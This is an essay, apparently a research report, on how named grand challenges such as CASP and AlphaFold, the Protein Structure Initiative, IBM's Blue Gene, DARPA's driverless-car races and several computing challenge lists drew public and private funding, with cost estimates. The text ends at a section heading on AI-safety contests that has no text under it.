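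Training the final system took less computing than people often assume. DeepMind ran it for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which it compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors. At $1 per core per hour, roughly Google's list price at the time, three weeks would have cost about $65,000. A well-funded university group could have paid for that, but not as easily for all the experiments that came before. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind had arrived at the first AlphaFold's simple design through such experiments, by quickly trying and discarding ideas that failed.

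The predictions also took a lot of computing power. Hassabis said that each protein at CASP14 needed between 5 and 40 graphics processors running for hours to days, and AlQuraishi couldn't work out why AlphaFold needed so much.

### "An indictment of academic science"

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay is best known for its angry second half, in which he called DeepMind's win "a serious indictment of academic science". Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, had worked on protein structure for decades. A DeepMind team of about ten, most of them machine-learning specialists, had beaten them all on a central problem of biochemistry.

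He partly blamed CASP. Groups hid their discoveries until the results came out, so the field properly exchanged ideas only once every two years, while machine-learning researchers typically did so every few months. He thought CASP had to continue, and that DeepMind's result would have been far less convincing without it, but he wanted researchers to share code and test one another's methods between rounds. He had published a standard dataset for this purpose. Universities also employed almost none of the well-paid software engineers that industrial laboratories rely on.

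He was even harsher about drug companies. He said that firms with hundreds of thousands of employees had let an outsider beat them on a problem that mattered more to them than to Google. He asked readers to imagine a drug company entering the ImageNet contest and easily beating every technology firm. That would be absurd, he argued, because technology firms do serious basic research in their own field.

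Many academics at the conference had consoled themselves by thinking that DeepMind's ideas were only a small step forward and that Google's money explained the rest. AlQuraishi admitted he had thought the same, but argued that simple ideas with large effects make good science, and that university groups together also had a fair amount of computing power. Xu, whose work had come closest to DeepMind's, replied at length in the comments, and AlQuraishi urged people to read the reply. The peer-reviewed version of the essay, published in *Bioinformatics*, included the science but not the criticism of universities and companies.

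The case against the drug companies is the weaker of the two, partly because AlQuraishi wrote two years later that he expected AlphaFold 2 to make little difference to drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a drug, he argued, comes long after anyone needs a protein's structure. Drug companies therefore stood to save little, and their rivals could use any method they published, so they had a sensible reason to stay out. His remaining argument, that basic research would have attracted talented people to these firms, is true but a much milder criticism.

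His complaint about universities is more convincing, although CASP's two-year cycle can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind worked to the same timetable and also kept its work secret between rounds. Its advantage was that ten people could share ideas with one another every day.

In 2020 AlQuraishi stood by most of the essay but put more weight on how DeepMind was organised. He credited the particular people on the team first, and then the fact that they were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, all working towards one goal. A university laboratory has to train students, who leave after a few years and need projects of their own. He suggested that public funders try the "fast and focused" approach on a few other problems, perhaps in climate science.

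He also saw drawbacks. Such a team is good at answering questions but not at finding them, which is most of the work in biology. If the problem had taken ten years instead of four, many laboratories would have published ideas, and some of those might have been useful elsewhere. Once somebody has solved a problem, it is hard to publish a different solution. He still said he would not have given up AlphaFold 2 for those ideas.

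### What DeepMind gave away

DeepMind was fairly open about the first AlphaFold. In 2018 it had no plans to release the code, but it gave two talks at the conference and answered questions at a poster session. AlQuraishi recalled that many groups could reproduce the results right away. DeepMind later published a paper in *Nature*, with some code.

Two years later he publicly criticised DeepMind's talk on AlphaFold 2 for its lack of detail, writing that it "barely resembled a methods talk". The abstract DeepMind had submitted to CASP also did not give competitors enough information to rebuild the system.

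DeepMind published the full method and code in 2021. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, it also opened a free database of predicted structures, where biologists could look up a protein without having to work with machine learning themselves. By July 2022 the database covered nearly all catalogued proteins, more than 200 million. At the end of 2024 Hassabis counted over 2 million users in 190 countries.

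In 2021 DeepMind also spun off Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that now works with Novartis and Eli Lilly. This gave the parent company, Alphabet, a reason to keep its best methods private. In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It offered access through a restricted website but did not release the code. That November it released the code for running the model and gave academic researchers access to the trained weights, the numbers that the network had learned. Commercial interests probably explain most of the delay and the restriction. Independent groups have since built their own versions, including ByteDance's Protenix.

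### The end of the team

DeepMind did not enter CASP in 2022, but it kept an AlphaFold team for several more years. The Financial Times reported on 29 July 2026 that the company had broken up the team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that most of the original authors had moved to other work inside the company, including enzyme design, fusion and projects based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Others had gone to Isomorphic, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left altogether. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, and two colleagues were leaving for Anthropic, a rival company. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

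Moult was not surprised that DeepMind left, because it had chosen a problem with a clear end point and reached it. As he put it, "they did it. What's the next mission?" Marks, whose own work had helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done exactly the same.

IBM left chess for much the same reason, but within months of its win. DeepMind kept working on structure prediction for years after its own win and produced AlphaFold 3, so meeting the score can't be the only reason it left CASP. In 2020, AlQuraishi predicted that the company would move on to protein complexes, then to DNA and small molecules, because those problems looked most like the one it had just solved and some had commercial value.

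Money and competition also mattered. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Google was also falling behind in general-purpose AI. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that its next large Gemini model had missed three release dates, and that engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding. Before Jumper left, Google had moved him and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, to a team trying to catch up on coding. People this good at machine learning had become more valuable on other projects, and DeepMind might have reassigned them even if nobody had solved the protein problem.

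The change goes beyond one team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. He said it had "evolved". DeepMind now also wants Gemini-based systems that can help scientists with many problems and eventually do part of the research themselves. In August Hassabis stopped running the company and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

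Moult doubted that the break-up would do serious harm, "because other people are now doing it, too". He is probably right, but only because of what DeepMind had already published. If DeepMind had left in December 2020, having made public only a vague talk and an abstract, other groups would have known that the problem could be solved but would have had to work out how themselves. The database and the prediction website are still running, and too many people have copies of the 2021 code for it to disappear.

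The remaining problems are less likely to attract another company in the same way. Moult mentioned proteins that switch between several shapes, and how other molecules bind to them. AlQuraishi's example was the folding process, the route a chain takes to its final shape. He expected DeepMind's scientists to want to work on it and their managers to refuse, because the company had already declared victory and would gain little more publicity. There was also hardly any experimental data on the process and no agreed way to score a prediction, so it did not meet two of Hassabis's three criteria.

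## Paying for the protein problem directly: structure programmes, the data bank and Blue Gene

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that other people had measured, mostly with public money. Governments had also paid academics for decades to work on predicting structures, while IBM and a hedge-fund billionaire built computers to simulate protein folding. Because these funders took different approaches to the same problem, we can compare what each of them got for their money.

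### A billion dollars for structures

In 2000 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that later paid for CASP, launched the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI). Genome projects were finding new proteins far faster than laboratories could measure their structures. NIGMS planned to sort proteins into families with similar sequences, measure the structure of one member of each large family, and use it as a template to model the rest.

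Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* described the initiative as a ten-year, $600 million effort, but it lasted 15 years and cost about $1.05 billion. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* gives $341 million for the first phase and a projected $425 million for the second. Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins* gives a figure of up to $290 million for the third.

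The PSI's centres solved nearly 7,000 structures with this money, according to *Structural Biology Highlights* from RCSB PDB, the American branch of the Protein Data Bank. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, put the total above 9,400, but the counts for PSI centres in their table add up to just under 6,900. The lower figure works out at about $150,000 per structure, including the cost of developing robots and software that other laboratories now use.

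The programme's own advisers visited the centres in 2003 and were "very impressed and highly encouraged", according to NIGMS's *Report to NIH Council on the Overall Progress*. Four years later an outside panel thought the centres were doing their assigned work well but had been assigned the wrong work. About 71% of the protein chains they had solved had no close relative in the archive, compared with 16% of those solved elsewhere. If a structure cost the same either way, the PSI was adding these new ones for less than a quarter of what they cost elsewhere. The panel nevertheless called the large centres "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research".

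One reason was that the centres chose proteins for their novelty, so biologists often did not know what a newly measured protein did. Another was that the PSI had covered few of the known protein families, and researchers were still discovering more. By the panel's rough count, there were 300,000 families of protein sequences, about 10,000 of which had a known structure. The PSI had supplied structures for some 15% of those 10,000, or less than 1% of all the families. The panel also complained that the PSI had spent only a small fraction of its money on prediction methods, although its plan depended on modelling the proteins that nobody measured.

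Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, replied that most new families were tiny, so measuring structures from the large ones would still cover a great many proteins. He added that experiments had established the function of about 35% of the PSI's proteins, and that computer analysis had suggested one for another 45%. His point about coverage is reasonable, but a suggested function is much less useful to a biologist than a tested one. NIGMS had judged the centres by the number of new structures, and they had delivered those, which shows that a grant programme can choose its measure of success as badly as a contest can.

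Berg and the panel agreed that the PSI was supplying most of the proteins CASP used to test its entrants. The PSI's laboratories were useful to CASP because they could tell which structures they would finish within the contest's four-month season. CASP, which cost well under $1 million a year, was therefore relying on a programme that cost about a hundred times as much.

In 2010 NIGMS redirected the PSI towards proteins that biologists cared about, and in September 2013 it announced that the programme would end. By then Congress had cut NIH's budget by 5%, and the agency was rejecting more than 80% of grant applications, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*. The institute's new director, Jon Lorsch, preferred to fund projects that researchers had proposed themselves. His advisory council thought the PSI had succeeded but had run its course. Gregory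 Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, said to "put a stake through its heart". He believed a few hundred independent researchers would have picked more relevant proteins.

Japan had a similar programme, Protein 3000, which aimed to solve 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199. It too had critics, who attacked it in the scientific press as the most expensive life-science project the government had ever funded. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, argue that these critics judged too soon, because the neural networks that later predicted structures so well needed an archive covering many kinds of protein, which such programmes aimed to provide. Daron Standley had worked at the Japanese branch of the data bank during the project, so he is defending his own side.

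How much these programmes contributed to AlphaFold is uncertain. Michalska and Joachimiak credit them with over 14,000 structures worldwide, about 8% of the number AlphaFold trained on, and the PSI's share was about 4%. The programmes produced a larger share of the unusual structures, and a network probably learns more from a new shape than from one closely related to a known shape. But measuring the effect would require retraining such a system without the programmes' structures.

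In 2007 the panel saw "no compelling evidence" that more novel structures would make modelling much more accurate. That was a fair judgement of the methods of the time, which copied one or a few templates. AlphaFold learned general patterns from the whole archive, so a structure could help it even if nobody knew what the protein did. The PSI's founders were right that broad coverage would eventually let people model nearly every protein, but they had expected a different method.

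### The archive

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life’s Building Blocks*. In 1977 it had 77, which fitted on a single magnetic tape, and the staff sent out 14 copies. Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* reports that the bank reached 10,000 structures in 1999, 100,000 in 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025.

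At first, researchers deposited structures voluntarily. In the 1980s the biochemist Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned to make deposition a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals gradually adopted the rule. The rule cost funders very little and probably did more to create AlphaFold's training data than any single grant programme.

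Running the archive is also cheap. In 2023 the American branch budgeted $2.8 million for checking new structures, $2.2 million for storing the collection and $2.5 million for distributing it. Checking came to about $420 for each new structure it processed, and storage to about $10 a year for each one it kept. The European and Asian branches check the structures from their own regions and have their own funders.

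The expensive part is measuring the structures. Berman and Burley estimate that it would cost about $21 billion to replace the 214,070 that the archive held in 2023. This is a rough figure based on an assumed cost of $100,000 per structure, as RCSB PDB's *Impact* explains. Pacific Standard gave a range of $50,000 to $250,000 for an average structure and $1 million to $2 million for a hard one. At the average range, the 170,000 structures available to AlphaFold cost between $8.5 billion and $42.5 billion, or $17 billion at the usual $100,000.

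Hardly any of this money was meant for prediction. Most laboratories measured a protein because they wanted to know how it worked or how a drug would bind to it, and they would have done so even if CASP and DeepMind had never existed. The full $17 billion therefore shouldn't be counted as a cost of the prediction problem.

### Grants for prediction

NIGMS also supported many of the scientists working on prediction, as its *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration* (2021) notes. The University of Washington, where David Baker's group developed Rosetta, also produced Foldit, an online game in which members of the public fold proteins by hand. According to NIGMS, watching people play Foldit helped inspire AlphaFold's developers to build an "intuitive" AI.

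Academic research on co-evolution, the tendency of touching amino acids to change together, contributed more directly. To find such pairs, researchers line up the sequences of related proteins and compare two columns, *i* and *j*. Let *f*ᵢ(*a*) be the share of proteins with amino acid *a* in column *i*, *f*ⱼ(*b*) the share with *b* in column *j*, and *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*,*b*) the share with both. A standard measure of how closely the columns vary together is

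mutual information = Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*,*b*) × log₂ [ *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*,*b*) / (*f*ᵢ(*a*) × *f*ⱼ(*b*)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. If the columns vary independently, every ratio is 1 and the total is zero. Suppose instead that half the proteins have a positively charged amino acid in column *i* and a negatively charged one in column *j*, and the other half have the reverse. Independent columns would produce each of those combinations only a quarter of the time, so both ratios are 2 and the total is 1 bit.

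This measure often gives false alarms. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will vary together even when they are far apart. Around 2011 several academic groups, including Debora Marks's, greatly reduced the problem by fitting one statistical model to all the columns at once, which separates direct links from indirect ones. Co-evolution was still an important technique in AlphaFold 2, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains. The method also needs thousands of protein sequences, which came largely from publicly funded genome projects.

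The cost of this research is hard to establish because the money came from many small grants in many countries. In 2018, Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that perhaps a few hundred academic researchers worked in the field. If an average of 200 had worked on the problem since CASP began in 1994, at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for IBM's engineers, the total would be about $700 million. The real figure could easily be half that, since students cost less and the field was smaller in the 1990s.

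### IBM's other grand challenge

In December 1999, two and a half years after Deep Blue's victory, IBM announced that it would spend $100 million over five years on a computer called Blue Gene. Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, reported that it would be 500 times faster than any existing machine and would first be used to model how proteins fold. It was to perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, or one petaflop. About 50 researchers were to work on the computer and "the protein folding Grand Challenge", according to text from IBM's internal website that an employee posted (Cecchi (1999), in *here 'they' go again*).

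IBM chose to simulate the physics, whereas AlphaFold later learned from known structures. A simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves each one very slightly, and starts again. For a time step Δ*t*,

new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × Δ*t*

new position = old position + new velocity × Δ*t*

Each time step in a protein simulation has to be about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, or the atoms will jump past each other. Following a protein for a ten-thousandth of a second therefore takes 100 billion steps. With 30,000 atoms, including the surrounding water, there are about 450 million pairs that might exert forces on each other. At 1,000 operations per pair, the whole simulation needs 4.5 × 10²² operations, which would take a petaflop computer about 17 months. Real programs avoid much of this work by approximating the forces between distant atoms, but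 many proteins take much longer than a ten-thousandth of a second to fold.

As a supercomputer, Blue Gene was a success. According to IBM's history, the first generation took five years and $100 million to develop, and in September 2004 it became the fastest computer in the world. The full machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, IBM's partner in the project, had 131,000 processors and performed 280 trillion operations a second, a little over a quarter of the promised speed. Its chief designer, Alan Gara, packed together huge numbers of low-power chips, and other manufacturers had to compete on energy use as well as speed. In 2010 a later version topped the ranking of the most energy-efficient supercomputers. IBM also received the National Medal of Technology and Innovation for the Blue Gene family.

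A result in protein science is much harder to find. IBM says Blue Gene gave more researchers the chance to study folding, but its examples of what the machine achieved are about car batteries, climate change and the evolution of the universe, and none is a discovery about how proteins fold.

IBM had announced two goals but set a numerical target only for speed. Engineers could measure their progress towards a petaflop every week, but nobody had said what would count as meeting the folding challenge. CASP had already held three rounds by then, and entering the next one would soon have shown IBM whether simulation could predict structures better than rival methods. However, IBM also wanted to understand how a protein reaches its final shape, which CASP does not score. Meanwhile, the company had a new line of supercomputers, so it had little reason to regret the outcome.

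David Shaw, a former computer science professor who made his fortune running a hedge fund, took simulation further with Anton, a computer designed only for that purpose. D. E. Shaw Research's *Core Technologies* calls the technique a "computational microscope", because it shows movements that experiments can't capture. Shaw paid for Anton himself, as The Next Platform reported of the third version, and the total cost is not public. This benefited NIH, which in 2010 paid $2.7 million for a Pittsburgh centre to house an Anton for two years, while Shaw's company provided the machine free of charge (Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (2010)). About 150 outside research groups have used an Anton without paying for it, according to Columbia Engineering's *David E. Shaw’s Supercomputer Is Uncovering Secrets of Human Biology*. Shaw took up proteins without a contest, but funders can't count on finding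 a billionaire with a background in computer science.

### Adding up the bill

DeepMind has not published AlphaFold's cost, but its accounts suggest that the earlier estimate of $12 million in salaries was too low. The company spent £468 million on staff and related costs in 2019, when it had about 1,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. A spokesperson confirmed that the year's costs included AlphaFold (The Next Web, 2021). At that average of £468,000 per employee, 80 person-years would cost £37 million, or about $48 million.

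Computing for experiments would be extra, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how much the company used. The final training run, estimated earlier at about $65,000, was a small part of the total cost by other estimates too. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) puts the run at under $1 million, and the blog post *How much did it cost to train AlphaFold2?* calculates that training OpenFold, an open copy, cost $150,000 to $200,000.

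| Item | Cost | Payer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running CASP, 1994–2020 | about $17 million | mostly public | the 2024 grant of $638,990 (NIH), applied to every year |
| Running the American branch of the data bank | $7.5 million a year | public | 2023 budget (Berman and Burley) |
| Measuring 170,000 structures | about $17 billion | mostly public | $100,000 each (RCSB PDB) |
| Protein Structure Initiative, 2000–2015 (overlaps with the row above) | about $1.05 billion | public | budgets and announced grants |
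| Academic prediction research, 1994–2018 | perhaps $350 million to $700 million | mostly public | guess at the number of researchers |
| Staff for AlphaFold 1 and 2, 2016–2020 | $12 million to $48 million | DeepMind | 80 person-years at two rates |
| First Blue Gene, 1999–2004 | $100 million | IBM | company figure |
| Anton | unknown, plus $2.7 million for hosting | David Shaw; NIH for hosting | NIH grant |

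CASP and DeepMind's staff together cost at most $65 million, less than half of one percent of the cost of measuring the protein structures AlphaFold learned from. Some accounts leave out that larger expense and credit a cheap contest with solving the protein problem. But in 1994 the archive of structures already existed and was growing for other reasons, so a funder who started CASP didn't have to pay for it. Spending another $17 million on a contest was therefore an excellent decision, though it would have been a poor one in a field with no data for the winning program to learn from.

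CASP attracted less private money than one might expect, even assuming that DeepMind would have spent nothing on proteins without it and that the higher staff estimate is right. On those assumptions, each dollar spent running CASP brought in less than three dollars from the company. Counting only CASP's costs in the four years DeepMind worked on the problem raises this to nearly 19 dollars. The lower ratio is fairer for judging the decision to start CASP, since nobody in 1994 could have known to wait until 2016. Neither ratio includes what academics learned from the earlier rounds.

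Direct funding had not failed, since grants paid for most of the data, the work on co-evolution and many of the structures on which CASP tested AlphaFold. But grants had not produced a large team of researchers and engineers working full time on one prediction system. About 5% of the PSI's budget would have paid for such a team, even at DeepMind's rates. NIH might have got a better return by spending that money on prediction, as the 2007 panel's complaint implies, but probably not at once. Neural networks only began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and a team that started in 2005 would have had far fewer structures to learn from.

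AlphaFold left problems unsolved, including predicting RNA structures and how drugs bind to proteins. If predicting RNA well took another 10,000 measured structures, at $100,000 each, the data would cost $1 billion, while a contest the size of CASP could run for ten years on about $6 million. The data for drug binding might be cheaper. Berman and Burley think drug companies are keeping at least 100,000 suitable structures as trade secrets and could release many of them without losing anything. Persuading them to do so might be worth more than another contest.

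## Other named challenges: which drew firms and which did not

Chess, Jeopardy and protein folding are famous because machines succeeded at them, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often naming a challenge works. Lists of challenges that experts drew up in advance are a fairer sample because they also include the ones that failed.

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out one of the earliest lists of challenges for AI in his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. It gave goals for the next thirty years. *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021) reviewed what had become of them.

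### Reddy's list

| Challenge | Mani's verdict in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Main payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World champion chess machine | Completed | Completed in 1997 | IBM |
| Mathematical discovery | Minor discoveries | Major results | AI companies |
| Translating telephone | Mostly done | An ordinary feature of phones | Public research, then Google, Microsoft and others |
| Accident-avoiding car | More than half done | Driverless taxis in some cities | DARPA, then Google |
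| Self-organizing systems, which learn by reading and watching | Moderate progress | AI models routinely pass school science exams | The Allen Institute for AI, then AI companies |
| Self-replicating systems, such as a factory in space that makes its own parts | A little progress | Still a distant goal | Mostly public agencies |

Firms have paid for much of the progress on five of the six challenges, but Reddy's list probably caused little of it. The Fredkin Prize for chess was eight years older than the list. Google and Microsoft built translation tools because huge numbers of people wanted them, without any agreed test of a translating telephone. Mani called that challenge only "mostly done" because metaphors, slang and doctors' notes still confused the software. Reddy first proposed a measurable version in 2019, in his lecture slides *Grand Challenges of AI*. It was speech translation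 among the top 100 languages with less than 5% error.

The two men also disagreed about the car challenge. Reddy considered it settled in 2005, when five vehicles finished a race across a desert. Mani held Reddy to his original goal of cutting the rate of deaths in car accidents by 80% to 90%. Between 1988 and 2018 the American rate fell by 27% per person and 51% per mile driven, partly because of airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving. The original goal was measurable, but it depended on every driver in the country, so no team could enter a machine and find out whether it had won. The desert race solved that problem by testing something much narrower.

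### From the desert to the taxi rank

Congress had decided that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council said in 2002 that this was not achievable, according to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* by Chris Urmson, who raced for Carnegie Mellon and later worked on Google's cars. Research on driverless road cars had also faded after a successful demonstration in 1997. DARPA responded with an inducement prize for a race between driverless vehicles. Urmson told Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) that when the race was announced, the consensus among roboticists was "too hard".

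| Year | Course | First prize | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | 15 | 0 |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | 23 | 5 |
| 2007 | About 60 miles in a mock city, with traffic | $2 million | 11 | 6 |

In DARPA's first race, in 2004, the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, went only 7.5 miles, and nobody won the money. DARPA (2014) says it announced the second race the next day. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and all but one of the 23 vehicles that started in 2005 went further than the previous year's best. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. The fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, spent the night in the desert and missed the ten-hour limit.

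The rules had something in common with CASP's. Teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start, so they couldn't rehearse it, and each had to publish a technical paper describing its vehicle. DARPA (2006) concluded in its report to Congress that the race had mostly been a contest of software, since every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's team relied heavily on machine learning. Urmson explains that its vehicle, Stanley, used lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to learn how to interpret camera images. This let it drive faster than with lidar alone.

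But the desert course had no traffic, and officials had paused the Carnegie Mellon vehicle that Stanley overtook. DARPA therefore held the 2007 Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air base, among other moving cars. About 150 officials judged the vehicles using the California driver's handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Carnegie Mellon won, Stanford took the $1 million second prize and Virginia Tech the $500,000 third prize. This time DARPA also offered 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, so the event was partly direct funding.

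DARPA told Congress that the 2005 race had cost about $7.8 million plus the prize. Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* gives a DARPA estimate of $22 million, including the prize and publicity. The $22 million may also cover the first race, or the time of the roughly 100 government staff who helped.

The teams put in much more than the prize was worth. The most successful vehicles cost well over $1 million each, much of it in donated equipment, according to The Register (2006). More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 entries that reached the 2005 semi-finals, often in their own time. If each person contributed a quarter of a year's work, at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for IBM's engineers, their labor was worth about $38 million. That is nearly four times the lower figure for DARPA's spending and less than twice the higher one.

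Some companies were involved from the start. Stanford's sponsors in 2005 included Volkswagen and Android, the phone-software company that Google bought that year. Google's co-founder Larry Page also went to the race. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, describes Page's visit in Jalopnik's *Google Founder Disguised Himself During A Driverless Car Race*.

Google started its own car project in 2009. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin gave the engineers a new challenge, to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). By October 2010 the team had about 15 members, led by Thrun. Eight of them, including Urmson, had ties to Carnegie Mellon. Google said it had hired some of the best engineers from the DARPA races, according to socalTECH's *Google Unveils Self-Driving Car Effort* (2010). IEEE Spectrum's *The Unknown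 Start-up That Built Google’s First Self-Driving Car* argues that Anthony Levandowski, not Thrun, was the main force behind the project. Levandowski had entered a self-driving motorcycle in the 2005 race, so by either account Google got its leading people from the contest.

It is harder to say whether Google would have built self-driving cars without the races. Thrun said Page had believed in the technology for longer than Thrun had realised, so the races probably didn't give Page the idea. They did show that the technology could work and whom to hire. IBM found its chess team and Google found its image-recognition experts in much the same way.

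In 2010 Thrun expected deployment to be more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). His estimate was about right. The project, now called Waymo, launched a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with a safety driver in the car. In October 2020 it opened fully driverless rides to the public there, 13 years after the Urban Challenge and 16 after the first race.

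Google had spent $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, according to documents from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, and investors, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, put in about $3 billion more in 2020. That is at least $4 billion before the public could hail a driverless car, not counting whatever Alphabet spent between 2016 and 2019. If each of the three races cost DARPA $22 million, over $60 of private money followed every public dollar. But most of the private money paid for turning a prototype into a product that Google wanted to own. If Page would have started a few years later without the races, only the cost of starting early can be credited to them.

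Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026. It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month. But its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. DARPA had wanted self-driving supply convoys for war zones, and the army fell far short of Congress's target for 2015. The contest did attract a rich company, but that company then worked on a version of the problem it could sell.

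### Nine challenges from the Computing Research Association

The Computing Research Association, which represents the main academic and industrial computing laboratories in the United States, held a conference in 2002 to choose grand challenges for the field. It produced five:

- systems you can count on
- a teacher for every learner
- 911.net, an information system available everywhere
- augmented cognition
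- conquering complexity

*The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) says that most of these challenges lack specifics and measures, so progress is hard to judge. At least two of the goals are entirely subjective. Firms have since spent heavily on teaching software and on more reliable systems, but they had customers for both. A company's board seems unlikely to fund a goal as vague as "conquering complexity".

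In 2003, the fifty participants at a second conference, on computer security, tried to do better by agreeing that each challenge should have a deadline and a definition of success. Within ten years, they wanted to eradicate widespread viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a website with traffic), and to measure security risks as rigorously as banks measure financial ones. The other two goals were trustworthy systems for critical infrastructure and privacy controls that ordinary users could understand. The participants thought the four goals would cost $400 million to $600 million over ten years.

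In 2023 the conference's two chairs brought the group back together online. Many participants said the field had met none of the challenges, as DeMillo and Spafford (2025) report in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*. Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?* gives slightly better marks, with a B− for viruses and spam, an F for infrastructure, a D for privacy and an "incomplete" for measuring risk.

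Missing measures explain only part of this. Nobody found a common unit for risk, which means something different to a shop and to an army. "Eradicate" is a clear enough standard, but attackers kept changing their methods in response to new defences. Protein folding did not have this problem, because a protein keeps the same sequence while researchers spend decades trying to predict its shape. The participants also did not foresee cryptocurrency, which made online extortion much easier, or how many cheap connected devices there would be to attack.

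One draft shows that a precise target is little help when it rests on a misunderstanding of the problem. It called for an electronic system that could count the votes in a national election with 100% accuracy by November 2008. An American election consists of thousands of separate contests under different state and local rules, and voters make mistakes, so no single system could have met the target. The draft also left out other essentials, such as keeping ballots secret.

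Richard DeMillo, one of the chairs, told Georgia Tech that calling the exercise a failure was too harsh. He said that the National Science Foundation, DARPA and other agencies had considered the list when judging proposals, and that universities had built security programmes in response to it. DeMillo was assessing his own conference, but his claim is plausible. If he is right, the list helped agencies choose what to fund. Companies had their own reason to fight spam and viruses, because their customers were complaining.

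Part of the security problem did suit a contest. DARPA later ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave competitors access to their models for its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in the test software, so they could count how many each program found.

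Regli and colleagues now want computer scientists to set another grand challenge, one that meets five criteria: it should address an urgent need, be ambitious, be just barely feasible with new ideas, draw on several disciplines and have measurable progress. Chess would have failed at least the first. The criteria don't cover who would pay for the work or whether the necessary data exist, although both mattered a great deal for AlphaFold. The group has also had trouble finding a challenge. It held four online discussions with 36 people in 2024, then larger sessions with more than 70 and then 40, but these produced broad themes such as "understanding the world".

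### An exam that Watson was invited to take

The Allen Institute for AI, founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, launched a contest in October 2015 to see whose software could best answer multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. Competitors got thousands of sample questions to practise on, then ran their programs on a final set. The prizes were $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000.

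Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive, told the radio station KNKX that he would especially like IBM to enter Watson. IBM had been announcing that Watson would go to college and diagnose patients, and Etzioni first wanted to "make sure that Watson can ace the 8th grade science test."

IBM does not seem to have taken up the invitation. None of the three prizewinners came from the company, though an IBM team could have entered under another name and done badly. The best program answered about 59% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. IBM had little reason to take part, because a win would have brought only $50,000 and some publicity, while failing a school exam would have embarrassed a company that was selling Watson to hospitals. IBM had reasoned similarly when it refused Kasparov a rematch.

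The institute then paid its own researchers to solve the problem. Reddy gives the scores of their system, Aristo, on questions from New York's state science exam, limited to multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Methods that looked up relevant text got 58.1%. Adding programs that reasoned about the facts raised this to 72.2%, and adding large language models raised it to 90.7% in 2019. Google and others had been developing the language models behind this last and largest improvement for their own purposes, not because of the contest.

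### Contests in AI safety

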